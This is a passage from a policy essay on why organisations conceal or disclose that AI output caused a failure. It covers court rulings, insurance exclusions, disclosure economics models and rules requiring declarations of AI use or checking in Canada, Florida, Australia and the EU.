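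A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. The managing directors of a cosmetic treatment company are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot told a user that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two other titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company responded to a warning letter by immediately switching the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter to block the word. It admitted that the answers were wrong and called them a "regrettable technical oversight", but would not pay €260 in costs or sign a binding promise to stop.

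The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company and treated the easy repair as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along. The claimant already had the chatbot's answers, so the company's candour did not create its liability, but the repair helped to prove the case. American federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs, but they may accept it as proof of control if the defendant disputes having control.

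The company also argued that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. The court held that this did not matter. An operator therefore can't escape responsibility by saying that a model's workings are obscure, at least under the German law on misleading advertising. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

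Other courts and legislatures are rejecting the same excuse. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held a search engine operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI summaries, because the summaries were the operator's own content. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds no comparable American decision, but describes a California law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and other people's share of the fault.

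These rules help people harmed by a chatbot, but they may discourage disclosure. An operator that could once have hoped to shift the blame to the model now gains no legal protection by naming it as the cause. Doing so may also give a claimant evidence that staff used the output without checking it.

### Insurance that excludes AI

Most companies carry liability insurance, and until recently few policies mentioned AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent coverage", under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers have begun to write exclusions. In late 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions that remove cover for certain harms "arising out of" generative AI.

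The ISO forms apply to general liability policies, which cover matters such as injury, property damage and defamation, so they would make little difference to a consultant whose bad advice cost a client money. Professional liability policies cover that kind of mistake, and the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that applies to them, among others. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, written from the policyholder's side, quotes the wording, which excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any actual or alleged use of AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), this includes claims over a policyholder's failure to spot content that someone else made with AI.

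Under such an exclusion, who pays for a failure can depend on how it is described. In the hypothetical council's case, a benefits officer copied an out-of-date savings limit from a chatbot into a letter. The insurer will probably treat this as an ordinary professional mistake if the council records it as "officer used the wrong figure", but may refuse to pay if the record is "officer copied the figure from a chatbot". The council can't lawfully lie to its insurer, but it has a reason to stop investigating once it has traced the error to the officer.

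Courts might not read the exclusions so broadly. Policyholder Pulse notes that they usually interpret exclusions narrowly, and have sometimes upheld cover where the harm could have happened without the excluded conduct. It also argues that when a lawsuit mixes claims about AI with claims about ordinary mismanagement, the insurer may have to defend the policyholder against all of them. These arguments give a policyholder's lawyers a reason to emphasise causes other than the model.

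Nobody yet knows how much this matters. A presenter quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* said the language could produce "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". But in July 2026 a Verisk executive who had helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, and a coverage lawyer said no court had yet decided a leading case. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wanted a more nuanced approach. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over coverage. This is evidence that operators have an incentive not to mention the model when they explain a loss, but it doesn't show that any have acted on that incentive.

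Insurance can also encourage disclosure. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf. A business with this cover has a reason to identify the agent as the cause, because that is what the policy insures. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report on the failure before they settle a major claim. This would give operators a financial reason to find the cause, though the lead author works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from better data.

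An operator that tells its insurer the cause of a failure may still have to stay quiet in public. Many liability policies forbid policyholders to admit fault or promise payment without the insurer's consent.

### Investigations that lawyers run

An operator that expects a lawsuit will often ask its lawyers to direct the investigation. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and much of what they prepare for an expected lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a claimant's lawyer can still ask an officer under oath whether they used a chatbot. But the report on what happened and why may stay confidential, and an outsider who doesn't know about the chatbot may not think to ask.

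Lawyers may also limit what the organisation itself learns. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews about data breach investigations with lawyers, insurers, technical investigators and others. It reports that lawyers often told technical investigators not to make recommendations, restricted who could see their findings, or asked them not to write a report. The lawyers feared that a court might order the client to hand the report over.

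No comparable study covers failures caused by language models, but the same legal protections apply. A law firm might reasonably advise the council to withhold a report on its faulty letters from the benefits team. The team would then keep using the chatbot for other benefits because the people who know about the problem can't safely tell them.

### When silence is justified

Operators sometimes have good reasons for keeping a cause confidential. A hospital can't publish a patient's notes to explain how an AI scribe got the diagnosis wrong. An employer may owe confidentiality to the person who accepted the output. If an attacker could exploit the fault, the operator may need to fix it before describing it.

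An operator may also still be investigating. Early explanations are often wrong. The West Midlands chief constable, for example, told MPs that his force did not use AI and had to correct himself. Blaming a model before establishing that it produced the error would be just as misleading. But an unfinished inquiry justifies only a delay in explaining the cause, and the operator can say in the meantime that it is looking into whether a model was involved.

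Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for hiding the cause of most failures. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that it benefits society only when disclosure would stop innovators from recovering their investment. That could be true of a provider's training methods or a carefully designed set of instructions. It hardly seems to apply to the fact that a council officer copied a figure from a commercial chatbot, since anyone could do the same. Cofone and Strandburg see no case for trade secrecy when a government body designs its own decision system, because the public has already paid for the work.

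Operators also warn that people will game a system if they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions for gaming. The system must judge people by an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, and the disclosure must concern something that people can change. The change must be worthwhile for them, and must improve their result without making them more deserving. Suppose a chatbot approves any refund request that contains a certain phrase. Publishing the phrase before fixing the fault would meet all four conditions. Telling applicants that the council's letter gave the wrong savings limit would not meet them, because this information only helps eligible people to claim.

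Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure can be partial. An operator can tell the affected person that a model produced the error, give a regulator the full instructions and logs, and publish only a short account. If it won't tell any of these three audiences that a model was involved, privacy or trade secrecy probably isn't the real reason.

### The trust penalty

Disclosure can damage an operator's reputation even when nothing has gone wrong. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people react when someone discloses using AI. Participants judged professors, job applicants, designers and an investment fund, among others, and consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. For example, when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, students' trust fell by about 16%.

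Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a feeling that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. The penalty persisted when the disclosure was reworded and when it was compulsory. It was smaller among people who viewed technology favorably, so it may shrink as AI becomes more ordinary. The experiments tested how people react to learning that AI was used, not to learning that it had failed. A customer who already knows that a bill is wrong may react quite differently to hearing that a model wrote it.

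Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. This looks like an argument for honesty, but it depends on the chance of getting caught. Let A be the cost of admitting the cause, E the cost if someone else exposes it, and x the chance that they do. Silence is cheaper on average when

x × E < A

If exposure would harm an operator three times as much as an admission, an operator that cares only about harm to itself should stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. The chance may well be that high for a fake case in a court filing, but it is probably far lower for one wrong figure in a standard letter.

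Freelancers face this choice on every job, because their next contract may depend on a client's review. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 100 more freelancers and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI in their work. The most common of five approaches to disclosure was to reveal AI use only if the client asked.

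Many freelancers did not think of their undisclosed AI use as hidden. Nearly two thirds believed clients could recognise it most of the time just by looking at the work. One said that if clients didn't mention it, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'". But clients rated their confidence in spotting AI at only 3.11 out of 5, and the platforms gave them no detection tools. Clients generally wanted freelancers to volunteer the information, so a freelancer may take a client's silence as permission when the client has assumed that no AI was involved.

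The freelancers may also have overestimated the risk of being honest, since 81% of clients encouraged at least some use of AI. But the two sides disagreed about what counted as minor use. Freelancers saw drafting an email as a minor task, while clients saw it as a major one if the email was going to a customer.

Written policies did not solve the problem. In a further survey, Hwang and colleagues showed clients' AI policies to 100 other freelancers. Freelancers were more inclined to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged its use, but clients were more likely to demand disclosure under policies that discouraged or banned it. So the clients who most want to know about AI use are the least likely to be told. These findings rely on freelancers' accounts of their own habits and concern ordinary work, not failures. A freelancer who admitted AI use after a failure would also risk losing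 the fee.

### Why silence is not read as guilt

One might expect customers to assume the worst about an operator that won't explain a failure. Economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that customers should do so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981.

Suppose several operators have suffered similar failures. The true cause of each failure would reveal how well the operator managed its use of the model, measured by a quality score between 0 and 1. An operator that sent a chatbot's letters without reading them might score near 0, and one whose careful checks missed a very unusual error might score near 1. Outsiders think every score is equally likely. Each operator can publish the true cause with proof or say nothing, but it can't lie. It wants outsiders to estimate its quality as highly as possible.

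If every operator stays silent, outsiders estimate each one's quality at 0.5, the average. Any operator above 0.5 then does better by publishing. Once those operators have published, the silent ones must all be below 0.5, so outsiders lower their estimate for them to 0.25. Operators between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by publishing too. This continues until only the worst operator has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can correctly infer low quality from silence.

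This argument assumes that every operator knows its own quality, and that outsiders know it does. In 1985, the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that the argument can fail without that assumption. Suppose an operator has found the cause with probability q, and can't prove its ignorance if it hasn't. Outsiders then can't tell an operator with nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result.

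Let t be the quality that outsiders assign to a silent operator. An operator that knows its quality will publish if it is above t and stay silent if it is below. The silent group therefore includes all the operators that don't know, whose average quality is 1/2, and the informed operators below t, whose average is t/2. Outsiders' estimate must equal the average of the whole group:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

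Rearranging gives

qt²/2 + (1 − q)t − (1 − q)/2 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)). Because quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of informed operators that stay silent.

| Chance that an operator knows the cause (q) | Informed operators that stay silent (t) | All operators that are hiding the cause (qt) | Silent operators that are hiding the cause |
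|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 9% | 90% |

When q is 0.5, the worst 41% of informed operators stay silent, and outsiders give each of them a score of 0.41. An operator whose true quality is zero therefore looks only slightly worse than average. The score is reasonable because 71% of silent operators don't know the cause.

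When q rises to 0.9, only the worst 24% of informed operators stay silent, but far more operators are informed, so the share of all operators hiding something hardly changes. The main difference is that outsiders find silence more suspicious and lower their rating of a silent operator to 0.24. Better records would therefore make it harder to benefit from silence, but would not immediately make operators more candid.

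The tribunal in *Moffatt* applied similar reasoning to one question, the size of a bereavement fare. Moffatt said an employee had quoted about C$380 each way, and Air Canada produced no evidence of a different fare. The tribunal assumed the airline would have produced such evidence if it had any, and accepted Moffatt's figure. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It was reasonable because an airline certainly knows its own fares, so q was close to 1. A tribunal could not so easily assume that a council knows where an employee found a number two years ago.

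Dye's model probably overstates how suspicious outsiders are. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Some players always had information, so the others should have assumed the worst when they withheld it. Many didn't, unless they got repeated feedback. Customers rarely get such feedback about an operator's explanations, and often they don't know that a failure occurred.

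The model also leaves out the costs of an admission. Suppose every operator knows the cause, but publishing it leads to claims and legal fees equivalent to losing 0.1 points of quality. An operator with quality t now gets t − 0.1 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.2, so the worst 20% stay silent even though none of them can claim not to know the cause.

In Dye's model, operators do better by finding out the cause, because they can publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. But an operator might prefer not to look if a court could force it to reveal what it found. That helps to explain why lawyers want control of an investigation, since confidentiality lets the operator learn the cause and still keep quiet about it.

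### Would partial disclosure help?

An operator might be willing to reveal part of the cause. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how much people gain from incomplete information about AI systems. Participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide for themselves or pick one of ten AI systems to decide for them. Some of the systems were "lemons", an economist's term for bad products that buyers can't distinguish from good ones.

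Participants who received no information about quality used AI too little when there were few bad systems and too much when there were many. Others saw each system's accuracy but not its data quality, which also mattered. Those participants were much better at avoiding bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The benefit shrank when most systems were bad.

Participants in a final group saw both measures. They avoided the lemons, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. This gives some support to an operator's fear that telling customers everything will make them too wary. Partial information, however, led people to choose better systems without reducing their overall use of AI.

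This suggests that one or two reliable facts about a failure, such as whether a model wrote the faulty passage and whether anyone checked it, could be useful even without a full technical account. But Erlei and colleagues decided what participants saw, and the scores were always true. A real operator can choose the facts that suit it, as Deloitte did when it disclosed an approved AI tool but not the tools it had linked to the false citations. Erlei and colleagues cite a similar pattern with food labels, where makers of healthier products volunteer nutritional information and others often don't. The experiment therefore supports requiring partial disclosure rather than leaving it to operators.

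### The employee who takes the blame

Sometimes an operator does explain a failure, but blames the person who accepted the model's output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

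One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded wrongly to a situation they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the focus on those mistakes hid the role of automation, which had left them with fewer chances to keep up their flying skills and then required them to take over at the worst moment.

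The same thing can happen in an office without anyone planning it. Suppose the council's managers had introduced the chatbot to save time and then doubled the number of letters each officer had to send, so that no officer could check every figure. It would still be true that the officer who copied the wrong figure failed to check it. But if the council disciplines that officer and investigates no further, the next one will have the same tool and the same workload.

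An employee who ignores a clear instruction and has plenty of time to check deserves some of the blame. To judge whether blame is fair, it helps to ask if a careful person in the same job, with the same time and information, would probably have caught the error. If not, disciplining the employee won't prevent the next failure.

A reputation for blaming staff also makes it harder for the operator to find causes. An employee who expects to take all the blame for an error will be tempted to delete the conversation and call the error a typing mistake, and many workers already conceal their use of AI. This lowers Dye's q, the chance that operators know the cause. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the share of informed operators that can comfortably stay silent rises from 24% to 41%. Senior managers can then truthfully say that they don't know what happened, and outsiders have more reason to believe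 managers who falsely say the same.

Le and Kunz's recommendation that operators make named individuals responsible for checking creates a conflict here. Naming people may well lead to more careful checking, but it also makes it clear whom to blame afterwards. An operator could reduce the conflict by holding people responsible for doing the check, but not for errors that a reasonable check would miss.

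### Does candour pay?

Hospitals are the best test of the claim that honesty is cheaper in the long run. For decades, their lawyers and insurers usually advised doctors to say little after a medical error. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors, apologising, and offering compensation when its own investigation found it at fault. It defended care it considered appropriate.

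*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims before and after this change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim closed in about 11 months instead of 16, and average monthly liability costs fell by more than half. But malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of this period, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from candour.

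A later study in Massachusetts did have a comparison group and found smaller effects. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), Kachalia, Sands and colleagues followed four hospitals that adopted a similar program. Some had better trends in new claims and legal defence costs than comparable hospitals, but most other measures didn't change significantly. No hospital's liability record got worse. The two studies are good evidence that candour need not be ruinous, though they don't prove that it saves money.

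That fear had a sensible basis. Most patients harmed by medical mistakes never sue, and some don't know there was a mistake. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) made this argument in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* and predicted that routine disclosure would probably increase litigation. Suppose 100 patients suffer harm and three would sue if nobody told them why. If disclosure persuades one of the three not to sue but prompts 5% of the other 97 to sue, the number of lawsuits rises from three to about seven.

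Research on apologies suggests this effect is real. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws did not generally reduce malpractice claims, and made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. One plausible reason is that a patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong, but may learn of a missed diagnosis only from the apology. The laws also encouraged doctors to apologise without requiring hospitals to offer anything else, whereas the Michigan program combined an apology with an investigation and, where appropriate, money.

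The hospital results probably apply best to operators in Air Canada's position. Moffatt already had a screenshot, knew the answer was wrong and was willing to pursue the claim, so the airline had little to gain by staying silent. A prompt refund would have cost it less than it eventually paid and avoided a published decision.

The council's 140 applicants, by contrast, believe the letter and have no plans to complain. If the council tells them that a chatbot supplied the wrong limit, it will have to pay arrears that most of them would never have claimed. It still owes them that money, but it can't expect disclosure to save as much as it costs. An operator that considers only its own costs will be most candid with the people who were going to find out anyway.

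## Rules that require AI use or checking to be declared in advance

An operator explaining a failure already knows what it will lose by being honest. Declaring in advance avoids this problem, because people make the declaration before anyone knows whether the work contains an error. Courts, governments and the EU now require such declarations, but they disagree about what people should declare.

### Declaring use and declaring checking

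A council might write on a letter, "We used a chatbot to draft this." The applicant has a reason to doubt the contents, but doesn't know whether anyone has checked them. If the council instead writes, "Priya Shah compared the savings limit with the current regulations on 3 March," the applicant knows who verified the figure and how, but not whether it came from a model.

A declaration that text has been checked can prevent an error, because someone has to check the text before they can honestly sign it. The council that wrongly refused 140 people would have found the new limit by looking up the regulations. A declaration that AI was used requires no work on the text, so it helps only if the recipient reacts to it or an investigator later uses it to look for the cause of an error.

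Declarations of AI use and declarations of checking can both become a formality. If every letter ends with "AI may have been used in preparing this document", readers cannot tell which letters to doubt. A template line such as "This document has been reviewed" is just as uninformative, since a review could mean anything from a skim to a line-by-line comparison with the law. Naming the source used to check a figure makes a false declaration riskier, because anyone can check whether the source supports the figure.

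### A Canadian court's rule on declaring AI use

The Federal Court of Canada began requiring parties to declare AI use in December 2023. The current version of its notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires the first paragraph of a document to state whether AI generated all of it or only certain paragraphs. Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, explained in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* that the purpose is to alert the other side, who may then look at each citation more carefully instead of assuming that the case exists.

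Almost nobody complied with the Federal Court's requirement to declare AI use. Chief Justice Crampton said that "only three or four" of nearly 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that when speakers at legal conferences asked who was using AI, more than half the room raised their hands. Some of those lawyers may not have used it for court documents, but that can hardly explain so few declarations.

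When so few people comply, the absence of a declaration means very little. Let u be the share of filings that people prepare with AI, and s the share of those that declare it. The chance that a filing without a declaration involved AI is

u(1 − s) / (1 − us)

Suppose people use AI for 20% of filings. If they declare it in 95% of those filings, only about 1% of the filings without a declaration involved AI, and an opponent can reasonably check them less carefully. If they declare it in only 1%, the figure is 19.8%, almost the same as if there were no rule, and an opponent who still checks less carefully is worse off than before the rule.

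The Federal Court mostly learns of undeclared AI use when a citation turns out to be false, so a lawyer who uses AI without declaring it but checks every citation runs almost no risk of being found out. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and disclose AI use requirements from the Federal Court* describes an immigration case in which the court could not find some of the authorities a lawyer had cited. The lawyer had not verified the citations, and admitted using an AI research tool only after several directions from the court. In what appears to be the same case, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally, its first such order over undisclosed AI use.

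### Florida's rule on citations

Several of Florida's judicial circuits had also ordered people to disclose AI use and certify that their filings were accurate. The Supreme Court of Florida called those orders reasonable in *In re* (2026), issued on 28 May, but replaced them with a single rule that does not mention AI. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer a chance to be heard, a judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Lower courts may no longer impose their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

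The new part of the rule is stricter than another part, which requires good grounds for a document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new part has no such qualification, so a lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation, though that belief may well affect the penalty.

The signer vouches for the result and doesn't have to describe a check. Signing counts as making the representation, even if the signer has never read the rule. The representation covers legal authorities but not factual claims. It is unclear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case if they give the right name and page number but misstate what it decided.

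Other courts combine the two declarations. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) quotes an order by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. The order requires anyone who uses generative AI in a filing to identify the tool and the passages it generated, and to certify that they have verified every citation. This gives the judge more information than Florida's rule, but someone who conceals their AI use also avoids the certification. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports that in Ontario, every factum (a written legal argument) must include a certification that its authorities are authentic, whether or not AI was involved.

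The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, proposes that lawyers need not declare AI use in statements of case, the documents that set out each side's position, as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility. It notes in its interim report that AI is becoming so embedded in legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to say when they have used it. The council does propose declarations when AI has generated evidence. This distinction makes sense because declaring AI use matters most when the recipient can't check the content independently, and a judge can look up a case but not what a witness remembers.

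### What Australia requires of consultants

Deloitte gave the Australian Government a faulty report on welfare penalties without mentioning the AI tools that had produced its false citations. The government has since changed how it hires consultants. *Appendix A*, a list of commitments in the government's AI plan for the public service, set the end of 2025 as the deadline for requiring suppliers on two large panels to disclose any planned use of AI. The panels are lists of approved suppliers that agencies can hire for management advice and staffing.

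Australia's Department of Finance rewrote the standard documents for requesting quotes and for the resulting contracts. An agency asking for quotes must now choose whether to allow AI. If it allows AI, the supplier must explain which systems it would use, how and how much it would use them, and how it would protect data. The contract limits the supplier to systems the agency has approved, and requires it to check the output and keep detailed records of its AI use. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026), a guide for agencies dated July, confirms that suppliers must describe their proposed use and warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

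These terms would have covered much, but not all, of what went wrong at Deloitte. The firm may not have planned its late use of AI on the citations when it quoted for the work, so it might not have declared that use in advance. It would still have been limited to approved systems, and the department could have used the records to find which passages to examine. The duty to check output would have helped less, because Deloitte's staff did review the citations and the department's summary of the new terms does not specify what a check must involve.

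The terms also leave a gap, because the duties to check output and keep AI records apply only if the agency has agreed to the use of AI. An agency that forbids AI gets a promise that the supplier won't use it, but the supplier has no special duties if someone uses it anyway. Freelancers told researchers they were less inclined to disclose AI use to clients who discouraged it, and consultants may react the same way. A duty to verify every source would protect the agency whether or not it allows AI.

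The Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reported that the government also planned a clause under which suppliers remain fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used". Under this clause, a consultant can't blame the model, but the client may not learn that one was used. An older set of optional clauses requires suppliers to get written approval before using AI. The law firm Mallesons, in *The DTA's model AI clauses*, advises agencies to think about how such clauses would work in practice instead of copying them into contracts and "hoping for the best".

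Britain gives public bodies more discretion. Under the UK Government's *PPN 017*, they "may wish to require suppliers to declare" AI use in delivering a service, so a department that doesn't ask may not find out about it.

### Article 50(4) and published text

The EU's AI Act regulates what operators tell the public. Article 50(4) requires an operator to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the operator publishes it to inform people about a matter of public interest. (It also covers deep fakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video.)

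The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly, to include public services, health, consumer safety and finance. An AI-generated summary of a news article about a town council's decision would need a label. The guidelines interpret "published" more narrowly, excluding internal documents and professional correspondence, so a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations needs no label. The hypothetical council's 140 letters probably wouldn't need one either, but a page on its website with the same wrong savings limit probably would.

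The operator does not need to label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard for review, someone who knows the subject must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review, so a publisher that uses a model to complete the footnotes of an approved report would probably have to review it again or label it.

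Article 50(4) lets a publisher check AI-written text instead of declaring that it used AI. The publisher doesn't have to tell readers about the check. It only has to make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the article, a person properly checked AI's work, or the publisher broke the law. Careful publishers benefit from the exception, but careless ones have a reason to describe a glance as a review, and a regulator would have to ask for evidence to tell which had happened.

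Operators' duty to label AI text under Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline to 2 December only for Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI output, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August. Operators don't have to label text they published before 2 August, but they do have to label AI text generated before that date if they publish it afterwards. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

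Unlike the Act, the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, and stated that the guidelines would apply only once adopted.

### What a creator gains by hiding

A rule requiring people to declare AI use works only if they gain more by declaring it than by hiding it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice on a content platform such as YouTube. The platform decides whether to require disclosure and how heavily to penalise concealment. Creators then decide whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Viewers respond to the content and its label, and their engagement produces revenue that the platform and creators share.

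Human work has a quality of 1. AI work has quality v and costs less to make. Viewers value it at only a fraction, f, of its quality if they know that AI made it, and f varies from creator to creator. The platform detects AI with probability β. If it catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers discount the work again by a factor k, and the creator pays a penalty p. Leaving out the platform's commission and the production cost, which are the same either way, a creator who uses AI gets

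fv by declaring it

(1 − β)v + β(fkv − p) by hiding it

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), viewers value it at 70% once they see a label, and the platform catches 60% of concealment. Suppose also that work caught without a label keeps 80% of its labelled value (k = 0.8), which is 0.56. With no penalty, declaring is worth 0.70 and hiding is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.56, or about 0.74, so the creator does better by hiding. A penalty above 0.06 for being caught would make declaring the better choice. If viewers valued labelled work at only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed 0.49. Creators who use AI therefore have the most reason to hide it from the audiences that care most about it.

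Wu and colleagues find that requiring creators to disclose AI use always reduces both the amount of unlabeled AI content that reaches viewers and creators' total profit. Because the requirement discourages AI use, it raises average quality when AI work is worse than human work and lowers it when AI work is better, unless AI is so good that everyone uses it anyway. The platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate.

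If AI becomes very good and the platform still has a disclosure rule, the platform profits most by setting no penalty for breaking it. With the values of β and k used above, about 77% of creators would then hide their use of AI. Better detection would only reduce the platform's profit, because it would expose popular content to the label discount.

These results describe a business that wants engagement, but courts and governments have other aims. The model also leaves out factual errors, so it can't predict whether disclosure prevents them. And it assumes that creators whom the platform wrongly accuses can clear themselves at no cost. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that detectors are often less than 80% accurate. If a detector is right 80% of the time and 10% of undeclared documents involve AI, it will correctly flag 8% of the documents and wrongly flag 18%. If a government issued a fine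 for every flagged document, more than two thirds of the fines would be for documents that didn't involve AI.

### Do declarations punish honest people?

The main objection to requiring declarations of AI use is that they put honest people at a disadvantage. People have less trust in those who disclose AI use, while those who hide it avoid this penalty. Judges seldom discover AI use in a court filing whose citations are all correct, so a careful lawyer's chance of being detected is close to zero, and declaring brings the lawyer only extra scrutiny.

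Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, wants courts to require disclosure but promise not to hold it against anyone. Even if judges keep that promise, it doesn't bind the opposing side. Crampton wanted declarations so that the other side would check more closely, and that scrutiny burdens the person who declared.

Requiring everyone to declare that they checked their work avoids this problem. Under Florida's rule, a lawyer who used a chatbot makes the same representation as one who worked from books, so neither looks worse, and hiding the chatbot doesn't exempt anyone. A judge can test the representation by searching for the cited case, without having to prove how the lawyer found it.

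Requiring the same declaration for every filing makes sense where the recipient can verify the result, as with citations. But Florida's courts may not routinely ask which filings involved AI, so they lose a clue that could help them find other errors from the same tool. A universal declaration also won't stop someone who signs without reading. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court, and Florida's signers already had to state that they had read the document. The new wording mainly makes the duty explicit and removes doubt about the judge's power to punish a breach.

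Requiring a declaration may do more for people without lawyers, who file most of the known fake citations, but only if they know how to check. Macintosh Zheng points to Canada's Social Security Tribunal, which tells people in plain language to search for a case in legal databases and warns that if they can't find it, it may not exist. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells people to correct the record as soon as they find an error. Few courts offer either kind of help, and without it, some people will sign in good faith after asking the chatbot that gave them the cases whether they are real.

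### Have these rules reduced errors?

There is no good evidence that any of these rules has reduced errors. Florida's rule is less than six months old, and Article 50(4) is even newer. Canada's Federal Court has had its rule for three years, but the tiny number of declarations suggests few people changed their behavior. The court was still penalizing a party for AI-invented case law in March 2026 (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*).

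The number of Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations rose from about 111 in March 2026 to 186 in early July, by Macintosh Zheng's count. This doesn't show that declarations fail, because only 19 of the 249 courts and tribunals surveyed required disclosure of AI use, and 167 had no AI policy. The rise may also reflect more people using AI or more judges looking for its mistakes.

A fall in the count wouldn't show that a rule works either, because the count includes only errors that courts notice. The count could even rise while filings improve, if the rule prompts judges to check more citations and write about what they find.

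## Reporting failures after they happen

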